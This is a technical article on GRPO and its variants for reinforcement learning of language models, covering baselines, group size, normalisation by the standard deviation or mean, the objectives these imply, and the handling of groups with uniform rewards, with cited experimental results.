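The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning that sampled 64 answers per prompt. According to *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026), the method became popular through the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Developers of other open models, including Qwen2.5, then adopted GRPO, and many researchers published variants of it.

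### Other prompts and earlier answers

Sampling a group for every prompt takes a lot of compute, and answers to other prompts provide some information about what reward to expect. The moving average in the REINFORCE row above uses the rewards of those answers. *REINFORCE++* (2025) normalises over the whole batch, typically about 1,024 answers, compared with perhaps 4 or 8 in a group. With so many answers, the mean hardly depends on any one of them. But a batch mean doesn't account for how difficult each prompt is. If the batch mean is 0.5, subtracting it gives a correct answer +0.5 whether the policy solves that prompt nine times in ten or once in ten.

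A shrinkage baseline combines the two sources. It pulls the noisy mean for one prompt towards the mean of the other prompts, $\bar r_{\text{other}}$:

$$b_i = (1-w)\,\bar r_{-i} + w\,\bar r_{\text{other}}, \qquad w = \frac{v}{v+\tau^2}.$$

Here $v$ is the sampling variance of $\bar r_{-i}$ and $\tau^2$ is the variance of the pass rates across prompts. The baseline gives other prompts more weight when the group is small or prompts are similar in difficulty. It leaves the expected gradient unchanged as long as neither the means nor the weight $w$ depends on answer $i$.

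If the pass rates in a large batch are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the mean squared advantage is the baseline's mean squared error plus an unavoidable 1/6.

| Baseline | Answers per prompt | Mean squared advantage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.500 |
| Mean of other prompts | 1 | 0.250 |
| Other answer to the prompt | 2 | 0.333 |
| Other answer, with shrinkage | 2 | 0.222 |
| Mean of the three other answers | 4 | 0.222 |
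| Mean of the three others, with shrinkage | 4 | 0.200 |
| Mean of the seven other answers | 8 | 0.190 |
| True pass rate | – | 0.167 |

The reward of a single other answer is a worse baseline than the mean reward on other prompts. Shrinkage reduces the noise as much as adding two answers to each group would. The reduction is large for a group of two and negligible for a group of 64, where $w$ is only 0.03.

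Earlier answers to the same prompt can also supply the baseline. Single-stream Policy Optimization (SPO), which Xu and Ding (2025), in *Single-stream Policy Optimization*, propose, samples one answer per prompt at each step and keeps a running estimate $\hat v$ of each prompt's pass rate. The advantage is $r - \hat v$, using the estimate from before the new answer, which keeps the baseline neutral. The algorithm then updates the estimate:

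$$\hat v \leftarrow \hat v + \frac{r - \hat v}{\rho N + 1}, \qquad \rho = 2^{-D/D_{\text{half}}}.$$

$N$ is the number of past observations, discounted for age. $D$ is the KL divergence between the current policy and the one that last answered the prompt, and $D_{\text{half}}$ is the divergence at which old observations lose half their weight. The algorithm keeps $\rho$ within fixed limits. For example, if $\hat v = 0.25$, $N = 8$ and $\rho = 0.875$, a correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75 and raises the estimate by an eighth of that, to 0.34. An outdated estimate makes the updates noisier but does not bias them.

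Xu and Ding obtained the first estimates by sampling eight answers to every prompt before training. This only has to be done once, and other runs that start from the same model can reuse the results. The method suits training that repeats the dataset many times. If each prompt comes up only once or twice, the baseline is little more than the original model's pass rate.

Xu and Ding trained Qwen3-8B, with access to a Python interpreter, and tested it on five sets of competition mathematics problems. SPO's baseline removed nearly half the variance of the raw rewards. When they sampled 32 answers per problem and took the most common one, the model averaged 63.8 per cent after training with SPO and 60.4 with GRPO. The average accuracy of individual answers was almost the same, at 56.0 per cent with SPO and 55.7 with GRPO, and GRPO was ahead on two of the five sets. SPO also normalises advantages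 over the batch and samples prompts of medium difficulty more often, so these results do not show the effect of the baseline alone.

A clearer benefit is that training can use an answer before the rest of its group finishes. In a simulation of agents whose attempts vary widely in duration, Xu and Ding started 48 attempts and needed 24 for a batch. Three complete groups of eight took 486 seconds to collect, while the first 24 attempts to finish took 112. These timings overstate the gain for real training, because a batch of the fastest attempts underrepresents long ones. Unless the algorithm uses the late attempts in a later batch, the policy learns mostly from tasks and strategies that finish quickly.

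Running estimates also help when there is no group mean to subtract. *Skip-Connected Policy Optimization for Implicit Advantage* (2026) uses them in a stage of training that includes only one segment of reasoning per problem.

### GRPO's gradient as an average over pairs

How much does GRPO lose by estimating the expected reward from a limited number of answers? Zhou and colleagues answer this by rewriting the update as a comparison of pairs. Let $s_i$ be the score function of answer $i$. The leave-one-out advantage is the average of $r_i - r_j$ over the other answers. Answers $i$ and $j$ together therefore contribute $s_i(r_i - r_j) + s_j(r_j - r_i)$, which gives

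$$\hat g = \frac{1}{G}\sum_i s_i\,(r_i - \bar r_{-i}) = \binom{G}{2}^{-1}\sum_{i<j} \tfrac{1}{2}\,(s_i - s_j)(r_i - r_j).$$

Each pair of answers shifts probability from the one with the lower reward to the one with the higher reward, in proportion to the difference in reward. With rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1, only four of the six pairs contribute, because the other two are ties.

Statisticians call an average of a symmetric function over all pairs in a sample a U-statistic. Wassily Hoeffding showed in 1948 how to split such averages into uncorrelated parts. Here the split is

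$$\hat g = g + (\hat g_{\text{oracle}} - g) + \text{residual},$$

where $g$ is the true gradient. The "oracle" is an imaginary algorithm that trains on the same answers but subtracts the exact expected reward for the prompt under the current policy. It knows how often the policy succeeds, not how to solve the problem. The squared error of the oracle's gradient shrinks in proportion to $1/G$, while the residual, which comes from estimating the baseline, adds an error that shrinks in proportion to $1/G^2$. Going from 8 to 64 answers thus reduces the first by a factor of 8 and the second by a factor of 64.

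To check this, Zhou and colleagues measured gradient errors on 500 arithmetic questions, using Qwen2.5 models with half a billion parameters. GRPO's error was close to the oracle's with groups of 8, and the two were almost indistinguishable with groups of 32 or 64. An update without a baseline had a larger error at every group size.

The main analysis assumes bounded rewards and leaves out division by the standard deviation, reused samples and the KL penalty, which a supplement covers separately. The further claim that no baseline based on the prompt alone can beat GRPO in large groups depends on the condition from the first section that the reward is uncorrelated with the squared size of the score function. That condition does not always hold.

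### Larger groups or more prompts

A developer who can afford $N$ answers per update has to divide them between $B$ prompts and $G$ answers per prompt, with $N = BG$. Zhou and colleagues show that the error then takes the form

$$\frac{c_1}{B} + \frac{c_2}{BG} + \frac{c_3}{BG^2} = \frac{1}{N}\left(c_1 G + c_2 + \frac{c_3}{G}\right).$$

The constant $c_1$ measures how much the true gradient varies between prompts, $c_2$ is the oracle's sampling noise, and $c_3$ reflects the noise from estimating the baseline. Larger groups reduce the $c_3$ term but leave fewer prompts, which increases the $c_1$ term. The best group size is $G^* = \sqrt{c_3/c_1}$, which is 16 if $c_3$ is 256 times $c_1$.

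The budget $N$ cancels out, so $G^*$ should stay the same however many answers a developer can sample. Zhou and colleagues extend this result from gradient errors to the final policy by assuming that the expected reward changes smoothly with the parameters and that training cannot get stuck at a policy worse than the best one. Even under these assumptions, their formula minimises only an upper bound on how far the final policy falls short of the best one.

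The experiments give the formula only weak support. With 1,024 answers per update, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct reached its highest accuracy on GSM8K with groups of 32 at every checkpoint except the first, but the differences between group sizes were mostly not statistically significant over five runs. On MATH, Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained once per setting. Groups of 64 did best with budgets of 1,024 and 2,048 answers, but groups of 128 did best with 4,096, although the theory predicts that the best size should not change with the budget. With 1,024 answers, accuracy also varied irregularly with group size: it was 76.8 per cent for groups of 4, 74.9 for 8, 77.5 for 16, 76.3 for 32 and 78.2 for 64. Random variation between runs could account for much of this irregularity.

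Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, tested the trade-off on a larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. They compared 128 prompts with 8 answers each against 64 prompts with 16 answers each, then doubled the number of prompts in both settings. Within each pair, accuracy curves on the 2024 and 2025 AIME and gradient sizes were similar at equal numbers of training answers. The total number of answers evidently mattered more than the number per prompt.

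This is compatible with the formula, because the middle term, $c_2/N$, does not depend on the group size and may dominate, and the sum of the other two terms changes little near the optimum. But Li and colleagues tested only groups of 8 and 16, so their result doesn't show whether groups of 2 or 128 would do as well.

They discarded groups in which every answer received the same reward and counted only the remaining answers. Their comparison therefore leaves out a possible saving from larger groups, which are less likely to be uniform and so may waste less generation. The *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) counts every generated answer and favours larger groups. Li and colleagues attribute this partly to fewer uniform groups on hard problems, but also to less interference between problems and more reliable solutions on problems the model can already solve.

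## Dividing by the standard deviation of the group

GRPO would be equivalent to RLOO with a lower learning rate if it didn't divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This division changes how much weight each prompt gets, and the change can be calculated exactly when rewards are 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.

### Correct answers against incorrect ones

Suppose $k$ of the $G$ answers in a group are correct. The mean reward is $k/G$, so each correct answer lies $1-k/G$ above the mean and each incorrect one $k/G$ below it. The variance and the standard deviation $s$ are

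$$s^2 = \frac{k}{G}\Big(1-\frac{k}{G}\Big)^2 + \Big(1-\frac{k}{G}\Big)\Big(\frac{k}{G}\Big)^2 = \frac{k(G-k)}{G^2}, \qquad s = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}.$$

Let $m_+$ be the mean score function (the gradient of the log-probability) of the correct answers and $m_-$ that of the incorrect ones. If the algorithm only subtracts the group mean, the update for this prompt is

$$\frac{1}{G}\Big( k\Big(1-\frac{k}{G}\Big) m_+ - (G-k)\frac{k}{G}\, m_- \Big) = \frac{k(G-k)}{G^2}\,(m_+ - m_-) = s^2\,(m_+ - m_-).$$

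GRPO divides every advantage by $s$, which leaves $s\,(m_+ - m_-)$. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) calls this the group-standard-deviation identity. It holds for policies with any number of parameters, as long as the group contains both correct and incorrect answers. It describes the first update on fresh samples and omits the KL penalty.

The version without the division belongs to Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right", which Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, proposed as a correction. (Dr. GRPO also drops GRPO's division by answer length, which is a separate change.) For any one group, the two updates point in the same direction and differ only in length. For $G = 8$, the numbers are:

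| Correct answers | GRPO advantage, correct | GRPO advantage, incorrect | Dr. GRPO advantage, correct | Dr. GRPO advantage, incorrect | GRPO multiplier, $s$ | Dr. GRPO multiplier, $s^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | +0.875 | −0.125 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | +0.75 | −0.25 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 4 | +1 | −1 | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 | +0.25 | −0.75 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
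| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | +0.125 | −0.875 | 0.33 | 0.11 |

### Where the update is largest

GRPO's update peaks when the group is evenly split between correct and incorrect answers, as Dr. GRPO's does, but the peak is less sharp. When only one of the eight answers is correct, that answer receives an advantage of +2.65, but the other seven receive −0.38. In an evenly split group, all eight answers have an advantage of size 1. The multiplier, which takes the whole group into account, is 0.33 for one correct answer and 0.50 for four. A group with one correct answer gets 66 per cent of the even-split multiplier under GRPO and 44 per cent under Dr. GRPO.

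This comparison holds the difference $m_+ - m_-$ fixed. Bay and Yearick describe $s$ as the length of the update, which is exact only if that difference has length 1, as it does for a policy with a single parameter. In a large model, the average over one correct answer is noisier than the average over four. If the score functions of all eight answers had the same length and were at right angles to each other, $m_+ - m_-$ would be longer in lopsided groups, just enough to give GRPO's update the same length in every mixed group. But the extra length would be sampling noise, which largely cancels over many prompts, so the multiplier is a better guide than the update's length to what a prompt contributes over training.

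### Pass rate and arcsine

What does each method maximise on average? Let $p$ be the pass rate, and let $M_+$ and $M_-$ be the expected score functions of correct and incorrect answers. The score function averages to zero over all answers, the same fact that makes a baseline neutral, and it follows that

$$\nabla_\theta\, p = p(1-p)\,(M_+ - M_-).$$

In a large group, $s^2$ is close to $p(1-p)$. Dr. GRPO's average update is therefore the gradient of the pass rate itself. GRPO's average update in a large group is

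$$\frac{\nabla_\theta\, p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \nabla_\theta \big( 2\arcsin\sqrt{p} \big).$$

Davis and Recht (2025) show in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* that dividing by the standard deviation makes GRPO maximise the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ over prompts, where $p$ is the pass rate on a prompt. Raising a prompt's pass rate from 1 to 5 per cent, or from 95 to 99 per cent, adds 0.25 to its term in this average, while raising it from 48 to 52 per cent adds only 0.08. Under Dr. GRPO, each of these improvements adds 0.04.

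GRPO weights a small gain in the pass rate $p$ by $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is lowest at a pass rate of 50 per cent. GRPO's update is still largest there, because the pass rate responds less to a change in the parameters when it is close to 0 or 1. For a one-parameter policy, the gradient of $p$ is 0.0475 at a pass rate of 5 per cent and 0.25 at 50 per cent. GRPO multiplies these gradients by 4.6 and 2, which gives 0.22 and 0.50. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore makes up for only part of the weaker response at the extremes.

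Statisticians use the same function to stabilise variance. The share of correct answers in a sample of $G$, written $\hat{p}$, has a variance of $p(1-p)/G$, which depends on $p$, while $2\arcsin\sqrt{\hat{p}}$ has a variance of roughly $1/G$ for most values of $p$.

Small groups reduce the extra weight that GRPO gives to hard prompts. At a pass rate of 5 per cent, two-thirds of groups of 8 contain no correct answer and produce no update. Bay and Yearick calculate that, with groups of 8, the average GRPO update on such a prompt is 54 per cent of what the large-group formula predicts, compared with 93 per cent on a prompt with a 50 per cent pass rate. Getting within 5 per cent of the formula takes 69 answers for the hard prompt and 11 for the easier one. With groups of 8, GRPO therefore weights a gain in pass rate on the hard prompt only 1.33 times as heavily as on the easier one, compared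 with 2.29 times in very large groups.

Davis and Recht also derive the exact objective for finite groups. Their result covers any rule under which an answer's advantage depends only on its own reward and on how many of the other answers are correct. The average update for a prompt is then a multiple of the gradient of its pass rate $p$. For GRPO the multiplier is positive at every group size, so GRPO always maximises an increasing function of $p$. Implementations add a small constant to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero, and as this constant grows, the objective approaches the plain pass rate. Dividing by the variance instead of the standard deviation would give an objective close to the log-odds, $\log\big(p/(1-p)\big)$, which puts even more weight on prompts with pass rates near 0 or 1.

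### Pass rates on a real problem set

How much the division matters in practice depends on how many prompts are very hard or very easy. Bay and Yearick estimated this with Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems that lists how often Llama-3.1-8B solved each one in 64 attempts. The model never solved 4.0 per cent of the problems and always solved 7.2 per cent. Assuming that each problem's update is proportional to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ under GRPO and to $p(1-p)$ under Dr. GRPO, they calculated how the total would be divided:

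| Problems | Dr. GRPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Solved less than 10 or more than 90 per cent of the time | 13.9% | 24.7% |
| Solved 40 to 60 per cent of the time | 22.8% | 17.5% |

These shares apply to very large groups. With groups of 8, the extreme problems' share rises only from 14.3 to 17.0 per cent. The calculation also assumes that $m_+ - m_-$ has the same length for every problem, and nobody measured the gradients of a language model to check this.

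Bay and Yearick then simulated training. They created 6,000 prompts, each with its own one-parameter policy, drew the starting pass rates from Big-Math and ran 150 updates with groups of 8. The hardest quarter of the prompts reached an average pass rate of 0.99 under GRPO and 0.88 under Dr. GRPO.

GRPO's weighting of prompts may not explain all of this lead. Because $s$ is never above 0.5, dividing by it at least doubles every update, so at the same learning rate GRPO would be ahead even if it treated all prompts alike. The prompts in the simulation also have separate parameters, so giving more weight to a hard prompt doesn't affect the others. In a language model, the weighting matters because learning to solve one prompt can help or harm performance on another.

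### Two meanings of bias

Liu and colleagues objected to the division because it gives more weight to questions that are too easy or too hard, which they called a "question-level difficulty bias". They pointed out that reinforcement learning researchers had long normalised advantages, but usually over a whole batch, as in PPO's whitening. Their argument is sound if the aim is to maximise the average pass rate. GRPO maximises a different objective, and drawing more samples per question does not correct this, because larger groups bring GRPO closer to the arcsine objective.

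Whether this is a defect depends on what developers want. Davis and Recht see no reason to replace the pass rate with another increasing function of it, but they don't consider the choice fundamental. All these objectives have the same solution when there is only one prompt, or when the model is flexible enough to answer every prompt correctly all the time. Davis and Recht compare the choice to that between logistic regression and support vector machines, which penalise errors differently but often produce similar classifiers. The choice matters in practice when training stops early or when improving on some prompts makes the model worse at others.

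*REINFORCE++* uses the word "bias" for a different problem, which arises because each answer's reward affects its own divisor. The proof treats the rewards for a prompt as a true mean plus independent Gaussian noise. If the noise has variance 1 and answer $i$ lies $\epsilon_i$ above the true mean, the expected square of the divisor is

$$\frac{G-1}{G^2}\,\big(\epsilon_i^2 + G - 1\big).$$

In a group of 8, this is 0.77 for an answer at the mean and 1.75 for one three standard deviations above it. An unusually good answer increases its own divisor, so its advantage is too small for its reward. The paper concludes that the GRPO advantage is a biased estimate of $\epsilon_i$ for any finite group size.

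This standard is too strict as a test of harm. Subtracting the group mean without dividing also fails it, since the expected advantage is then $(G-1)/G$ times $\epsilon_i$, but that factor only changes the learning rate. Pass-or-fail rewards also aren't Gaussian, and the result of Davis and Recht is more informative for them. The average update on a prompt still follows the gradient of its pass rate, even in a group of two, so the dependence between reward and divisor affects only how much weight the prompt gets.

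The two biases also respond to group size in opposite ways. Sampling more answers per prompt, such as 64 instead of 8, reduces the bias described in *REINFORCE++* but brings the difficulty weighting closer to its full strength.

The main risk of dividing by the standard deviation is that it can turn tiny differences between graded rewards into advantages as large as those from big differences. Pass-or-fail rewards avoid this because they are either equal or a full point apart. *REINFORCE++* also warns that the advantage can explode when all rewards in a group are nearly equal, but no advantage can exceed $\sqrt{G-1}$ in a group of size $G$. This limit is 2.65 in a group of 8 and 7.9 in a group of 64.

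### One divisor for the whole batch

For tasks with several sampled answers per prompt, *REINFORCE++* recommends subtracting the group mean and then normalising over the whole batch. In a batch of two groups of 8, one with a single correct answer and one with four, the group variances are 0.109 and 0.25. Their mean is 0.180, so the standard deviation of the batch after the subtraction is 0.42.

| Divisor | Multiplier, one correct answer | Multiplier, four correct answers | Ratio |
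|---|---|---|---|
| None (Dr. GRPO) | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| Standard deviation of the batch | 0.26 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| Standard deviation of the group (GRPO) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.66 |

Within a batch, dividing by the batch's standard deviation weights prompts exactly as Dr. GRPO does. The policy still learns to maximise its pass rate, but the effective learning rate varies between batches. If most groups in a batch have uniform rewards, the standard deviation is small and the remaining groups get larger updates.

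In the paper's test on mathematics problems, with a model that could run Python code, this method averaged 24.1 per cent over five test sets, compared with 22.6 per cent for GRPO. The two methods also computed the KL penalty differently, so the divisor may not explain the gap.

### The curvature argument

*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge, Liang and colleagues, 2026) defends the division as a way to choose the right step length for each prompt. The safe length of a gradient step depends on curvature, which measures how quickly the gradient changes as the parameters move. A long step can overshoot where curvature is high, while a short step makes needlessly slow progress where it is low.

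Ge and colleagues prove that the curvature of a prompt's pass rate is at most $4X^2\,p(1-p)$, where $X$ depends on how the model represents the possible answers. The surface is therefore almost flat at pass rates near 0 or 1, but a longer step is safe there only if the curvature stays low along the whole step. They show that it is at most $2.5\,X^2\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ over the distance that GRPO can move in one step. Dividing by $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ therefore makes the step longer where this bound on the curvature is smaller.

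They then compare upper bounds on how large the gradient can remain after a given number of steps. A smaller bound is a stronger guarantee that training has come close to a point where it can improve no further, but it does not prove that training is faster. GRPO's bound equals the bound for the method without division, multiplied by 2.5 times the average standard deviation of the rewards over all prompts and steps. GRPO's bound is therefore smaller if that average is below 0.4, the standard deviation for a prompt with a pass rate of 20 or 80 per cent. If every prompt had a pass rate of 50 per cent throughout training, GRPO's bound would be 25 per cent larger.

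The proof depends on several simplifications:

- Each question has exactly one correct answer.
- The policy is log-linear, which means that training adjusts the weights on fixed features of each answer.
- The algorithm knows every gradient and pass rate exactly.
- Learning from one prompt has no effect on any other.

Real training meets none of these conditions exactly. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Ge and colleagues found that the gradients of different prompts were nearly orthogonal at first, as the last condition requires, but became increasingly related during training. They also found a correlation of 0.41 between the variance of a prompt's rewards and an estimate of its curvature. This supports the basic idea but doesn't show that the standard deviation is the right divisor.

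The theory isn't specific to the standard deviation either. Ge and colleagues also prove that $p(1-p)$ can change only by a limited factor over a short step, so dividing by the variance would also be safe at a suitable learning rate, and it would allow even longer steps for very hard and very easy prompts. Sampling noise, which the proof leaves out, is a reason to avoid such a strong correction.

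### Experiments with three divisors

Ge and colleagues also compared the divisors directly by training the 1.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K with groups of 8. Every run used the group mean as the baseline, and the results are averages over three runs.

| Divisor | GSM8K, easy problems | GSM8K, hard problems | MATH, level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the group | 97.2 | 87.1 | 58.3 |
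| Standard deviation of the batch | 96.1 | 85.3 | 55.7 |
| None | 95.1 | 84.2 | 54.1 |

Dividing by the group's standard deviation performed best on all three sets, even though every method used the learning rate that worked best without division. Its lead over batch-wide division is clearer on MATH than on the hard GSM8K problems, where the lead is less than twice the standard error and could be due to chance.

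The timing fits the idea that dividing by the standard deviation helps when prompts differ in difficulty. In the first 100 iterations, the three methods performed alike because the groups that produced an update had similar pass rates. The pass rates then spread out, and by iteration 300 division was about 7 points ahead of no division on the hard problems. By the end, the lead had shrunk to 2.9 points.

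The benefit disappeared in a test with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which could already solve 68 per cent of its training problems. Averaged over the last three evaluations and three runs, accuracy on those problems was 85.9 per cent with division by the group's standard deviation, 85.4 with division by the batch's and 86.1 with no division. The variation between runs was 0.6 points. On a harder training set, dividing by the group's standard deviation scored about 2 points higher than dividing by the batch's and about 6 points higher than not dividing on problems from AMC, another American competition, but each method was run only once.

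Ge and colleagues mention two reasons to expect small differences in such experiments. With groups of 8, $1/s$ ranges only from 2 to 3, so the division can change the relative weight of two prompts by a factor of 1.5 at most. The optimizer, AdamW, also largely cancels any constant factor that all gradients share. But both reasons apply equally to the smaller model. Ge and colleagues think the larger model showed no effect mainly because it had already solved many of the problems, and the few prompts left to learn from had similar pass rates.

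The paper's own variant, IS-GRPO, did best in that test, with 87.1 per cent. It divides by the group's standard deviation, $s$, but also selects prompts in proportion to a running estimate of $s$. A prompt with an $s$ of 0.25 is selected half as often as one with an $s$ of 0.5, but dividing by $s$ scales its advantages up by twice as much. The two effects cancel, so on average IS-GRPO follows the gradient of the ordinary pass rate, apart from errors in the estimates. Its lead of one point over no division is small, but it suggests that training can become more efficient without adopting the arcsine objective. Most of the gain probably comes from drawing fewer samples for problems that the model always or never solves.

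### Dividing by the mean

If hard prompts deserve more weight, there are more direct ways to give it to them. GRPO favours very easy prompts as much as very hard ones. Tajwar and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, propose MaxRL, which subtracts the group mean and then divides by that same mean. If $k$ of $G$ answers are correct, a correct answer has an advantage of $(G-k)/k$ and an incorrect one always has −1. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) writes the resulting update in the same form as GRPO's. Averaged over the group, it is

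$$\Big(1-\frac{k}{G}\Big)(m_+ - m_-).$$

In a group of 8, the multiplier is 0.875 for one correct answer, 0.5 for four and 0.125 for seven. MaxRL therefore pushes hardest on the prompts that the policy rarely solves, which GRPO only appears to do. If no answer is correct, MaxRL makes no update.

In large groups, the average update is $\nabla_\theta\, p / p = \nabla_\theta \log p$, so MaxRL maximises the logarithm of the pass rate. Doubling a pass rate therefore raises the objective by the same amount whether the rate goes from 1 to 2 per cent or from 50 to 100 per cent. This is the maximum-likelihood objective used in ordinary supervised training, where a classifier learns to maximise the log-probability of the correct label.

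The weights below show how much a small gain in a prompt's pass rate counts relative to the same gain at a pass rate of 50 per cent.

| Pass rate | Dr. GRPO | GRPO, G = 8 | GRPO, very large groups | MaxRL, G = 8 | MaxRL, very large groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 1.33 | 2.29 | 3.04 | 10 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 95% | 1 | 1.33 | 2.29 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

With finite groups, MaxRL maximises an approximation to the logarithm. The gradient of $\log p$ equals an infinite sum,

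$$\nabla_\theta \log p = \sum_{j=1}^{\infty} \frac{1}{j}\, \nabla_\theta\, \text{pass@}j, \qquad \text{pass@}j = 1-(1-p)^j,$$

where pass@$j$ is the probability that at least one of $j$ attempts succeeds. Ordinary reinforcement learning keeps only the first term, the pass rate. Tajwar and colleagues prove that MaxRL with $G$ answers follows the first $G-1$ terms exactly. Sampling more answers therefore changes the objective itself as well as reducing noise. *RL2ML* (2026) extends this idea to other objectives between expected reward and maximum likelihood.

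It is less clear that maximum likelihood is the right principle here. A labelled image normally has one correct label, but a mathematics problem has many acceptable solutions. Davis and Recht argue that $\log p$ has no natural interpretation as a likelihood unless there is a single correct answer. Tajwar and colleagues avoid this problem by grouping all answers that the verifier accepts into a single outcome. That makes the mathematics consistent, but it doesn't explain why raising $p$ from 1 to 2 per cent should count as much as raising it from 50 to 100.

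The case for MaxRL therefore depends mainly on experiments. Tajwar and colleagues trained a small transformer with about 3 million parameters to find paths through a million mazes. MaxRL with 4 attempts per maze did better than RLOO with 128, and MaxRL with 16 did better than GRPO with 128.

In one test, a 360-million-parameter model was trained on GSM8K for up to 50 passes. GRPO and RLOO reached their best accuracy after about 10 passes. MaxRL learned more slowly but overtook both after about 30 passes and kept improving. With GRPO and RLOO, the model's probability of solving a problem at least once in many attempts fell well below its level before training, but with MaxRL it stayed above that level for much of the training.

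The largest models in these experiments were Qwen3 base models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, trained on about 50,000 mathematics problems with 16 answers per problem. MaxRL roughly matched or exceeded GRPO's single-attempt accuracy on four test sets. It also had a higher success rate over many attempts than both GRPO and the original model in seven of eight combinations of model and test set. With a perfect verifier to pick out correct answers, the MaxRL models needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer attempts than the GRPO models to reach the same success rate.

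MaxRL's objective is a weighted sum of pass@$j$, so it trains for something close to success over many attempts. It improves this much more than single-attempt accuracy, which makes it most attractive when users can generate many answers and check them, as with programs or formal proofs. Its derivation also requires pass-or-fail rewards. MaxRL divides by the mean reward, which can be negative when the rewards are a reward model's scores, unlike the standard deviation that GRPO divides by. Dividing by a negative mean would reverse the sign of every advantage.

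## Groups in which every answer gets the same reward

Like MaxRL, the methods GRPO, Dr. GRPO and RLOO make no update on a prompt when every sampled answer fails or every one succeeds. If all $G$ rewards in a group are equal, each reward equals the group mean and also the mean of the others, so every advantage is zero. A KL penalty would still act on these answers, but their rewards have no influence on the policy. (If a secondary reward, for example for formatting, differs within the group, it alone determines the advantages.)

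### How often groups are uniform

If the policy solves a prompt with probability $p$, all $G$ answers are correct with probability $p^G$ and all are wrong with probability $(1-p)^G$. The probability of a uniform group is therefore

$$u = p^G + (1-p)^G.$$

With $G = 8$, the probability of a uniform group is $2/256$, or 0.8 per cent, at a pass rate of 50 per cent. It is 43 per cent at a pass rate of 10 per cent and 66 per cent at 5 per cent. The formula is symmetric, so uniform groups are as likely at pass rates of 90 and 95 per cent as at 10 and 5 per cent.

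| Pass rate | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 10% or 90% | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 5% or 95% | 66% | 44% | 4% |
| 1% or 99% | 92% | 85% | 53% |
| Average over Big-Math | 44% | 32% | 17% |

The last row comes from Bay and Yearick, who applied the formula to the pass rates listed in Big-Math. When they instead drew groups of 8 from the 64 recorded attempts at each problem, 43 per cent of the groups were uniform. These figures are for one fixed model, Llama-3.1-8B, on one collection of problems, and a stronger model or a filtered dataset would give a different rate. The formula also overstates the share of uniform groups, because it treats every group from the 11 per cent of problems with 0 or 64 successes as uniform, whatever the group size. A problem with a true pass rate of 1 per cent would go unsolved in 64 attempts about half the time.

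As a prompt's pass rate rises from 5 to 50 per cent, its share of uniform groups falls from 66 per cent to under 1 per cent, but the share climbs to 92 per cent when the pass rate reaches 99 per cent. Successful training therefore eventually produces more and more groups from which the policy learns nothing. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, reports that the share of prompts with only correct answers kept rising during training. Fewer prompts then contribute to each update, which makes it smaller and noisier.

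### Dynamic sampling

DAPO's remedy is dynamic sampling, which replaces uniform groups before the update:

1. Sample a batch of prompts, generate 16 answers to each and score them.
2. Discard every group whose answers are all correct or all wrong, and store the others.
3. If fewer than 512 groups are in store, sample more prompts and repeat.
4. Once the store is full, compute the advantages and update the policy.

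DAPO started with GRPO, which brought Qwen2.5-32B to a score of 30 on the 2024 AIME, and added its techniques one at a time. Dynamic sampling was added last and produced the largest gain, from 42 to 50. The gain might have been different if dynamic sampling had been added first. In a separate comparison on a baseline setting, training reached the same performance faster with dynamic sampling.

Replacing uniform groups requires more generation for each update, however. If 44 per cent of groups are uniform, filling a batch of 512 takes about 914 prompts, or 1.8 times as many. If 80 per cent are uniform, it takes five times as many. The DAPO paper argues that this need not slow training, because a few very long answers usually determine how long each round of generation takes.

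*Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that DAPO, which uses dynamic sampling, needed substantially more compute than GRPO. With Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and groups of 8, generating answers took 192 seconds per step under DAPO and 104 under GRPO. Over 1,000 steps, DAPO used 905 GPU-hours and GRPO 528. *Yuan3.0 Flash* (2026) reports that a refined form of dynamic sampling improved training efficiency by 53 per cent over ordinary DAPO.

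### Choosing prompts before generating answers

Another approach, which takes less computation, is to avoid prompts that are likely to produce uniform groups. Polaris, which Zhao and colleagues include in their comparison, divides training into stages. At the start of each stage, the current policy answers the whole training set, and the algorithm drops the prompts that the policy has mastered or cannot solve. Between these checks, the list goes out of date as the policy changes. The checks also need enough samples to be reliable. A single all-correct group is weak evidence of mastery, because a policy that fails a prompt one time in ten still gets all eight answers right 43 per cent of the time.

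Zhao and colleagues' own method, DEPO, predicts difficulty from the text of the prompt. A small BERT model learns to predict the average reward of the policy's answers, using the results that training produces anyway. After the first 100 steps, the algorithm starts generating answers only for prompts with a predicted pass rate between 20 and 80 per cent. If the predictions were accurate, at most 17 per cent of the remaining groups would be uniform with groups of 8.

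The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, averaged over five sets of mathematics problems.

| Method | Average accuracy | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 37.9 | 528 |
| Polaris | 38.7 | 584 |
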